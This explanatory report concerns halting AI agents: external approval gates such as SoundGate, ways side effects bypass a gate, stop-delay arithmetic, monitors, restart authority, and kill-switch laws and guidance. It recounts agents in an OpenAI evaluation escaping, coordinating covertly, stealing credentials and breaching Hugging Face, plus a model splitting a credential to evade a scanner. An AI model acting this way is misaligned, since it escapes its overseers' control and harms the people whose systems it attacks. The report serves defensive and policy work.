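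The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, is further along, but its finished work covers an agent's access, not whether it keeps running. API Evangelist, a site that tracks software interfaces, reports that the foundation approved two relevant specifications in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework carries security notices between services, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what some of those notices mean. *CAEP-Spec* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) includes a "session revoked" notice, which reports that a session is no longer valid. A tool server that received one could refuse the returns agent's next request, but the agent would keep running.

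Olivier, writing for the OpenID Foundation, says the group behind these specifications is extending them to agents. A profile that would make different companies' versions of CAEP work together has been delayed. According to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), public review opened in July, but in September the group decided to revise the text and restart the review. In June, a separate foundation group adopted working drafts on requesting approval for an action and on authorising MCP tool calls.

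NIST, the US standards agency, does not appear to have published a standard for suspending agents. None of the finished standards described here requires an agent to stop its run on request.

### Can a paused run continue in another framework?

No current standard appears to make this possible. A2A has no pause among its core operations. A task can wait for input or authorisation, but only the remote agent can start that wait, and it does so when it needs something. The same agent then continues the task, because A2A does not transfer an agent's internal state.

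The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar limit. A task's state stays on its tool server, and later requests carry a label that routes them back there. When a tool needs more information, MCP's July revision has the agent resend its original request with the missing answer. A tool that does part of its work before asking must therefore avoid repeating that work when the request is resent. LangGraph interrupts raise the same problem.

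The shop can still move the job without moving the run. It could export a plain list of the buyers, the correct amounts, and the processor's reference for every refund already made, then give the list to a new agent in any framework. The new agent would lack the old one's conversation and plans, but the list contains most of what it needs for refunds.

### Why parallel steps must wait, leak or ask permission

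A shared gate avoids the chain of commands because it acts at the point of payment. Khan's argument about parallel steps supports this approach. If a refund is waiting for approval while an email is ready in the same step, the email must wait too, go out before the refund is approved, or need permission from a component outside the step's schedule. These are the only possible outcomes because only the step's own schedule or something outside it can delay the email.

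Khan accepts that a framework could build such a gate itself. The case for an external gate is practical, since one gate can serve several frameworks and does not depend on each vendor releasing a fix and keeping it in later versions. With a built-in gate, though, developers wouldn't have to find and install another program.

### How SoundGate decides

Khan's SoundGate is a small program that runs separately from the agent. The developer puts a wrapper around each consequential tool, which takes about 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript. Before the tool acts, the wrapper sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, such as "refund-order-1047", and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies its rules in a fixed order.

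1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and the tool goes ahead.

Suppose the kettle agent requests an €80 refund for order 1047. If a colleague rejects it and the agent submits the same request again, SoundGate refuses it. If the colleague approves it and LangGraph later reruns the node, SoundGate refuses the repeat, so the customer gets the money only once. After the employee cancels the run, SoundGate refuses every further request from that run, including a refund from a worker thread that Python could not stop. The agent receives each refusal as an ordinary tool result, so it does not crash.

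Each approval or rejection carries a code that only someone with a secret key can produce, so the agent can't approve its own refunds. A developer can also add a timer that rejects any request nobody has answered, which is safer than letting the agent resume when the time runs out.

SoundGate holds only actions that the shop has marked for approval. If refunds above €40 need approval but emails do not, it holds an €80 refund but releases the email promising it. This is the problem that alarmed the colleague in the kettle case. To prevent it, the shop has to mark both actions, and someone then has to decide on both.

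SoundGate also has no command for pausing a whole run. If every refund needs approval, the shop can get a similar effect by leaving the requests unanswered. Otherwise the employee has to cancel the run, and Khan describes no way to undo a cancellation. The shop would then continue under a new run name, but SoundGate detects duplicates only within a single run. If the new run requested a second refund for order 1047, SoundGate would release it, so the shop still needs the processor to detect repeats.

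### What the tests showed

Khan repeated the live-model experiment on LangGraph with every consequential action going through SoundGate. None of the runs let an action take effect during the pause, compared with 215 of 1,200 without SoundGate. GPT-4o also had no such leaks in 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 300 on LangGraph.js.

The finding of zero leaks rests mainly on the 215 runs in which a model produced the risky combination, since the others had nothing to leak. The comparison also favours SoundGate because it added an approval gate to the consequential action, which had none in the original workflow. A LangGraph developer could have added the same gate inside the framework. The live runs therefore show that SoundGate works with real models, but not that an external gate is the only way to prevent this leak.

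The case for SoundGate is stronger for cancellation, because no setting in the Python frameworks stops a blocking tool on a worker thread. In scripted tests on all six frameworks, SoundGate blocked every type of failure that Khan had found in each. It also held an action during an approval wait on Temporal.

A gate that refused everything would also pass these tests, so Khan checked whether SoundGate lets legitimate work through. GPT-4o handled 20 simulated retail conversations with SoundGate and 20 without it. SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent requested and added about 1.1 milliseconds to each, with a maximum of 3.3. A typical conversation lasted about 38 seconds either way. The test approved every change automatically, so the added time doesn't include how long a person would take to decide.

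Success differed in 8 of the 20 pairs of conversations, with SoundGate's run doing better in three and worse in five. Khan attributes these differences to randomness in the models, which is plausible because SoundGate refused nothing. However, 20 pairs are too few to show that the success rates are equal.

SoundGate can also save its decisions to disk before it replies, and in this mode it handled about 12,000 requests a second. After Khan killed and restarted it, it still refused duplicate requests and requests from cancelled runs. If the wrappers cannot reach SoundGate, they block the action, so a crash would stop all the shop's refunds through the gate, including correct ones.

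### What Khan proved

The formal verification covers a model of SoundGate's decision rules. Khan used the proof tool Verus to show that, when requests arrive one at a time, the rules never release a rejected action, an action from a cancelled run or the same action twice in one run. They also hold any action that needs approval until a decision is made.

Real requests can arrive at the same time, so a second tool checked every possible order of events for a limited number of runs and actions, covering about 75 million states in the largest case. Another proof extended the result to any number of runs and actions.

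To check the actual program against the model, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through both and found no difference in their decisions. Another tool tried every possible interleaving of two threads in small tests of the real code. This is strong testing, but as Khan acknowledges, it does not prove that the program matches the model.

The work also revealed two faults that ordinary tests had missed. One could have released the same action twice, and the other recorded a late rejection for an action that SoundGate had already released. Khan fixed both. The proofs do not cover the operating system, the network code, or any tool that runs without a SoundGate check.

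### What can get around the gate?

A shared gate works only if every side effect must pass through it, a condition called complete mediation. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Krti Tallam traces the idea to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, who required a system to check every access to every object. Real agents can bypass such a check in several ways.

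**Unwrapped tools.** If a developer forgets to wrap the refund tool, it pays customers without SoundGate's approval. Khan supplies a scanner that looks for direct calls to consequential tools, but it misses calls that are chosen while the program runs and calls inside other people's libraries. A stronger remedy is to have the operating system block every network connection from the tool except the one to SoundGate. When Khan ran the five Python frameworks under this restriction, an unwrapped tool's attempt to connect elsewhere failed with an error. The shop would notice a refund tool that never works much sooner than refunds paid without approval.

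A tool that can connect only to SoundGate cannot reach the payment processor, so another program on the gate's side would have to send the refunds that SoundGate releases. Khan's framework tests did not need that program because they used scripted models and no outside services.

**Local files and shared memory.** A tool can start some side effects without using the network. The agent might save a list of refunds in a folder, and the accounting software might read the list and pay the refunds overnight. Khan tested a tool that tried to write a file, contact another local program and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without restrictions and failed once a Linux filter blocked the necessary system calls. That filter forbids all file writing, but a second Linux feature can permit it in one chosen folder. The shop would have to make sure the accounting software does not read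 that folder.

**Hosted platforms.** Like Khan, the shop cannot get inside an agent that runs on a vendor's servers. It cannot wrap the vendor's built-in tools or restrict their network access, so a hosted agent with its own browser or email tool can act outside the gate.

The shop can still control actions that need something only it holds. It could keep the processor's credential to itself and require the returns company's agent to request refunds through a tool on the shop's server, with SoundGate behind it. The employee could then block those refunds without the returns company's cooperation and without knowing which framework it uses.

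### Choosing between a command and a gate

| | Shared command | Shared gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Code at every boundary to translate and forward the stop | A wrapper for every consequential tool, plus rules that close other routes |
| Trust | Every company and framework in the chain | The gate, the operating system and the people who approve actions |
| Coverage | Any agent that supports the protocol and chooses to comply | Any agent whose side effects must pass through the gate |
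| Effect on the run | Ends it, if everyone complies | Leaves it running without permission to act |
| If part of it fails | Refunds may continue | Refunds stop, including correct ones |

Adding a gate takes more work than Khan's figure of 22 lines suggests. The harder part is finding every tool that can change something, which Khan considers the real work of integration. This might take an afternoon for a small shop with one refund tool, but a company with hundreds of tools might never be sure it had found them all.

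The kettle shop should gate its refund tool first, because a single wrong call costs money and the shop can add the gate without anyone else's agreement. The shop still needs cancellation commands to stop work beyond the gate, such as emails that the returns company sends from its own account. It also needs them to end the agents' runs, because an agent whose refunds SoundGate keeps blocking can continue to call the model, at the shop's expense, until a command or a limit stops it.

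## Who triggers the stop, and how fast does it take effect?

The shop's cancellation commands have no effect until someone decides to send them. By then the kettle agent may have been issuing €80 refunds for some time, and it will issue more before the command takes effect.

### Four delays

The time between an agent's first wrong action and its last has four parts. Detection ends when a person or program notices that something may be wrong. Decision ends when someone with the authority to do so orders a stop. Delivery ends when the order reaches the software that has to carry it out, and completion ends when work already in progress has finished. If an agent makes r tool calls a minute, the number it makes in that time is

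N = r × (detection + decision + delivery + completion)

with each delay in minutes.

Suppose the kettle agent makes 20 tool calls a minute, 12 of them refunds. An employee notices the wrong amounts after 10 minutes and needs another 5 to reach a manager who can order a stop. The order takes 30 seconds to reach the harness, which then lets the current round finish, taking another 15 seconds.

| Part | Delay | Tool calls | Wrong refunds | Overpayment |
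|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 min | 200 | 120 | €4,800 |
| Decision | 5 min | 100 | 60 | €2,400 |
| Delivery | 30 s | 10 | 6 | €240 |
| Completion | 15 s | 5 | 3 | €120 |
| Total | 15 min 45 s | 315 | 189 | €7,560 |

Delivering the stop order instantly would prevent only 10 of the 315 calls, while letting the employee stop the agent without asking the manager would prevent 100. Delivery speed matters more with many agents, since 700 agents working at this rate would make about 233 calls every second.

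The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes that people in charge of defence systems must be able to interrupt consequential actions "within the time the mission requires". The shop can calculate its own time limit from the loss it will accept. If it will accept €400, the agent can make 10 wrong refunds, which takes 50 seconds. No employee could reliably notice the error, decide and act that quickly, so the shop needs an automatic trigger or a limit on each refund.

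### How long OpenAI took to stop its agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 probably has the most detailed public record of such delays. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and the agents got software through a package repository called Artifactory. OpenAI published the times of its main responses in a technical report that August.

The first security alert in that account came on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for open connections on other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice, but the port sweep may have looked like part of the hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*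 reports that an internal team had seen an agent use the message board a month earlier, along with cases of forbidden internet access.

The agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26 and kept using it until their traffic made the service unavailable late on July 4. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC the next day, found the compromise, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy was running by 01:16 on July 6. Responders took nine days to find the break-in, then acted within hours.

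OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Responders had blocked the route they knew about, but agents reached the internet by another route at 00:06 on July 8. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize that the agents were communicating with one another. Colleagues had found the message board more than a week earlier, so part of the failure was that this information did not reach them.

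*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what may have been an accidental stop. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. The researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, suspect that an outside process killed the agents but did not examine how those runs ended. OpenAI's timeline lists no stop at that time. The remaining agents went on to copy Hugging Face's source code, and Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. One agent that lost access wrongly concluded from the errors that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. It might have carried on if someone had restored its access.

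Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests to the systems that manage accounts and permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, took control of the machine beneath their container, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI does not give a reason for the delay. The alert did not identify ExploitGym as the source, so responders had to work out which workload was responsible. It was also 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 fell on weekends too, but OpenAI does not name staffing as a cause.

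The stop took much longer to carry out than to order. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20. That day it found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, nine days after the agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) blames inadequate monitoring for this gap.

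By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the internal research models involved was shut down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and of models derived from it. It didn't shut down another, little-used version from the same family until July 29, because it hadn't known about every copy.

The independent investigation supports only part of this timeline. Wijk and colleagues also report the outage of July 4, the investigation the next day and the approval to restart on July 7, after which OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. But they relied on OpenAI for some of these facts, and their agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response process and everything after July 13. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the advice of June 27 and the long gap on July 19. Both reflect badly on the company, so there is little reason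 to doubt that they happened, but the explanations remain uncertain.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped a smaller incident much faster. On the morning of July 28, its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. The reviewers already knew the evaluation, which may have helped. But detection was slow here as well. The unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, according to the AISI paper quoted by Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*.

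### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's most serious alerts now page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default on June 27, when staff needed a reason to stop the run.

For the July 19 alert, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. Its effect on June 27 is harder to judge. The port sweep was real, so responders could not have dismissed it as a false alarm. But the deadline covers only the most serious alerts, and someone might have rated a port sweep during a hacking test as less serious. OpenAI is now defining severity levels and plans to include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries.

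The alerts come from several layers of monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

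If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, an agent making 20 tool calls a minute can make 1,200 calls before anyone orders a pause. That one-hour delay might have been short enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from their first command on one server to administrative control across several groups of machines. It would be far too long for the kettle shop, which would overpay by €28,800.

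OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A page is useful only if someone acts on it, so OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if the paged staff do not respond within a short time. It is also developing a tool to halt all evaluations or all agents of a given type across the company. Axios reports that the eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

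### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger can stop an agent without waiting for a human decision, but it works only if the problem produces a signal that the trigger can detect.

| Trigger | What happens with the €80 refunds | What could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending above €12,000 | It stops the agent after 150 refunds, when the shop has overpaid by €6,000 | Staff add more buyers to the recall but forget to raise the limit |
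| Too many errors | Nothing, because the processor accepts every refund | The processor has an outage |
| Too many calls a minute | Nothing, because the agent works at its usual speed | The shop has an unusually busy day |
| Another model reviews the agent's work | It may notice the amount if it can see the purchase price | A manager has approved extra compensation |
| A supervisor misses a check-in | Nothing, if the supervisor checks in without looking at the amounts | The supervisor's connection fails |

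The first three triggers take few resources to run and behave predictably. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular told IT Brew that a gateway can watch for sudden jumps in call rates and unusually large data requests. These signals could help catch an agent that an attacker is using to copy a database, but not the kettle agent. The best trigger for the shop would compare each refund with the purchase price and fire before the first €80 left the account.

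Rules that look at one action at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to use a credential but failed because a scanner recognised the credential. The model then split it into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI now has another model review the whole session. The reviewing model can pause the work and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. In a replay of a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

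A monitor can still miss many attacks. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 attacks every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. An automatic stop that depended on the monitor would never have started for half of the attacks. Anthropic had designed the attacks specially, so the result is not a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour.

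With missed check-ins, the agent stops unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. This is useful when the monitoring itself fails. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on July 19 included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and an agent that disabled such a tool would trigger no further alerts. If the agent's access depended on a regular signal from the monitor, disabling the monitor would end that access, although an attacker who could forge the signal would defeat this arrangement. A short-lived credential is a simpler version of the same idea.

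### The price of a false alarm

Harmful runs are rare, so even an accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 100. It is right about 99% of the runs, yet about 100 of its 109 alarms are false.

Whether it should stop runs automatically depends on what each kind of stop is worth. If H is the harm that a correct stop prevents and C is the cost of a mistaken one, automatic stops are worthwhile when

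9 × H > 100 × C

so H has to be at least about 11 times C. A wrongly paused refund run makes some buyers wait half an hour, while a correct pause may save thousands of euros, so the shop should stop refunds automatically. An order search can do so little harm that the shop should probably let a person decide. A pause also makes C smaller than a forced kill would.

Mistaken stops also do less direct harm. The security company Check Point warns that users may try to get around controls that interrupt their work too readily, according to the Finnish technology outlet ETN. A stop can leave a software migration or a customer's request half finished. Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch for models that many companies use could itself cause economic harm if triggered too aggressively or without clear standards. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious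 and has since been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

Check Point would reserve immediate, automatic stops for agents that an attacker has taken over, since people cannot react quickly enough. It considers overeager agents a much more common problem and prefers to steer them by blocking a dangerous action and offering a safe alternative. In its experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents completed nearly as many tasks as with no protection. Check Point sells security products and ran the tests in a research setting, so the results may not carry over to a real shop.

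### Who may restart the agent?

IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should control the stop button when a company uses AI inside another firm's software. There is a good case for letting either of them stop the agent. The vendor can see a fault that affects many customers, while only the customer knows the details of its own business, such as a shop's €40 price for a kettle. Fewer people should be able to restart the agent, because a mistaken restart can bring back the original danger, while a mistaken stop usually only wastes time.

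OpenAI's restart on July 7 illustrates the risk. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory had failed on July 6, which may have looked reassuring, but agents got through less than two days later. After the attack became known, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and reviewed research workloads one by one before letting them resume. In August it was still working out who would have the authority to pause activity and approve restarting it.

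In voluntary guidance published in October 2026, US government agencies advised developers to resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Staff should first check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. These checks might not have prevented what followed on July 7, because the agents escaped through a vulnerability that OpenAI did not know about. The checks would be more likely to reveal a shutdown mechanism that no longer worked.

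A restart rule can also be built into the software. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting an agent recover by itself from a brief halt but requiring a registered person to lift a persistent one. The system prepares a record of the agent's state and the cause of the halt. The person then decides whether to allow the restart, refuse it, or change the agent's approved baseline. They give a reason and sign the record with a private key. Because the signature covers both the evidence and the decision, nobody can later alter either without detection. An organisation can also require signatures from several people. When the rule required two signatures, the software rejected all 2,000 simulated attempts to restart with one stolen key.

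That result mainly confirms that the software counts signatures correctly. Fernandez accepts that a person with a valid key can still approve a bad restart, and that the signature only shows who did it. The kettle shop should therefore choose its approver carefully. The employee who promised customers their money by Friday has a reason to hurry, so a colleague from accounts could check the corrected amount and the processor's records before signing. OpenAI's session monitor leaves the restart decision to the user, which is convenient after a false alarm but risky because the user wants the work finished.

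### Stand-down drills

An organisation can measure these delays before an emergency by running the stand-down drill that an article in Homeland Security Newswire recommends. The article argues that agents should pass this drill before they get any access to an organisation's systems, and it cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason to test agents as a team.

Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a way to test a stop command. An authorised employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending notification and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks, without relying on the agent's dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded all of this. Tsipursky suggests that an outside evaluator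 could confirm the result, particularly when a supplier reports no problems.

The kettle shop could run a drill in which its three agents issue one-cent refunds to a list of its own test accounts. It would start the drill by adding a two-cent refund without telling the staff on duty. It would then record when someone noticed, when someone ordered the stop, when the harness received the order, and when the processor accepted its last refund. These times would let the shop measure all four delays. A drill that begins with the stop order would measure only the last two, which made up 45 seconds of the nearly 16 minutes in the example.

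A drill on a Tuesday morning would not show how long the shop needs to stop the agent at five o'clock on a Sunday. The shop should also practise the restart, since a run that resumes from the wrong place could pay the test accounts twice. Neither article reports results from an actual drill, so it is unclear how often organisations would pass. Tsipursky recommends fixing any failure before giving the agent more permissions.

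## What do laws and official guidance require?

No EU or US federal rule on AI appears to require the kettle shop to test a stop mechanism, so it can decide for itself whether to run such a drill. An EU law requires some AI systems to have a stop function, but that requirement applies only from December 2027. Several US bills would make kill switches compulsory, but none had become law by early December 2026. The most practical instructions come from government security agencies, and following them is voluntary.

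### A stop button in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system be able to monitor it, recognise when it malfunctions and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

This duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider can build the stop into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about how strong a stop a given system needs.

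The article does not define a safe state. The provider of a refund agent would have to decide whether "safe" means only that no new refunds start, or also that staff know which refunds already in transit went through.

A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses on the Act's list or plays a safety role in a product that EU law already regulates. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of listed uses. The shop's agent refunds kettles, which resembles none of these, so Article 14 would almost certainly not cover it. Article 14 might apply if the agent also decided which customers could pay in instalments.

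The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It took effect a week before the original date. The rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from August 2, 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready to assess systems. Machinery is now handled separately, and the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

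A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore sell a recruitment agent in November 2027 without the required stop and leave it that way. How long such an exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing an agent's model counts as a significant change, since companies do this often.

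Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt and does not require it to be tested. Providers must separately show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, in some cases to an outside assessor, who could ask for a demonstration of the halt. The July regulation created a category of assessor expertise that includes "Agentic AI".

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, is the most detailed of the US kill-switch bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23. Lieu's office has published a text dated July 13.

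The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after. The kettle shop is far too small to be covered, but its model provider might be.

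The secretary, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to require every covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, the computation that produces the model's replies;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

Suspending an account is the most selective of these, but if the shop's three agents share one account with the model provider, suspending it stops the order search along with the refunds.

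In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office says the bill also requires companies to be able to throttle their systems and establishes a graduated response. The bill's text, however, only requires the secretary to consider mandating graduated measures, such as slowing the model's replies, cutting its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

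The government could order a company to act only after the secretary had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds, and none counts if it happens during structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
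- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of lost control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The definition doesn't require harm. Read literally, it could even cover an agent that tries to pay €80 when its operator wanted €40, although shutting down a model would hardly be a proportionate response.

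In other respects the list is surprisingly narrow. Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the attack on Hugging Face and to the security concerns that led the government to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the power to issue orders might not have been available in either case. OpenAI's agents were working on an evaluation when they escaped, so the exclusion for testing might apply, although the government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The Fable 5 case fits even less well, because the government acted on a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and the list doesn't include that kind of weakness.

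An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Verification matters because a confirmation can be wrong, as it was in Liu and colleagues' revocation experiment.

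A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal, so a mistaken order could last a week before the company had an answer. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Fines could reach $20 million a day for breaking the rules on orders and $2 million a day for other violations. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, less than even the lower maximum fine. A company that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to pay the higher fine and keep the model running. The government could then ask a court to intervene.

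### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. By his description, any advanced AI model sold in the United States would need a kill switch, and the model's developer would decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, a step that requires every senator's consent. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the subject first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would add delay. According to ITPro, Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

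The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to the kettle shop's problem because it deals with single agents inside an organisation's own network. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the bill on September 9. It would have NIST write guidance on keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them, and revoking any agent's access at any time. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents. The guidance would be optional for a private shop.

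As introduced in July, a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber. Any that have not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

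An executive order from California Governor Gavin Newsom asks experts for recommendations, which Gulf News reports are to cover emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. This request does not itself require any company to install a shutoff.

### What security agencies advise

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It does not explicitly require a kill switch, but many of its recommendations would make an agent easier to stop.

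The agencies want people to be able to interrupt an agent during a task, and high-impact actions to wait for human approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Each agent should have its own identity and keys. Its permissions should shrink automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and it should stop and refer the decision to a person when a situation is uncertain. If this stop relies only on an instruction to the model, it is a cooperative halt and may fail. The agencies also recommend constraints that agents cannot override.

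One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the kettle shop. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and adds a scheduling component from another supplier. The system checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the old permissions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Withdrawing a permission in the middle of a run would have no effect on such a system. The agencies recommend checking authorisation centrally at every request. At one refund every five seconds, the kettle shop could easily handle the extra checks.

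The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, summarised the guidance for British organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC advises them to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it. If the kettle shop had done this, its employee might not have spent five minutes looking for a manager.

The NCSC went further on August 20, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it told organisations to make sure they can halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by disconnecting an agent from the network and its model. It also warned them not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. Khan's tests of framework cancellations support that warning.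 The NCSC said formal guidance would eventually replace this interim advice.

Australia's guidance for its own public service is more explicit about kill switches. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026), published on June 4, recommends kill switches and rollback to quickly halt an agent and restore "the last known safe state".

### How the texts compare with a good stop

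A good stop preserves the agent's state, affects only its intended targets and works across different software. The texts cover these properties unevenly.

| Text and status | What it addresses | Does it preserve state? | Does it limit the stop to its target? | Does it cover different software? | Does it demand proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (law, applies from December 2027) | One high-risk system | Only if a "safe state" requires it | It covers one system but has no rule for the parts inside | Yes | The article contains no test |
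| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A large model and the company behind it | Weights and telemetry, but not customers' runs | It can single out an account or a pattern of use | Yes, if the agents use that company's model | Yes, after a government order |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (bill) | Single agents | Not in the sponsors' summary | Yes, through each agent's access | That is the aim of the standards | Not in the sponsors' summary |
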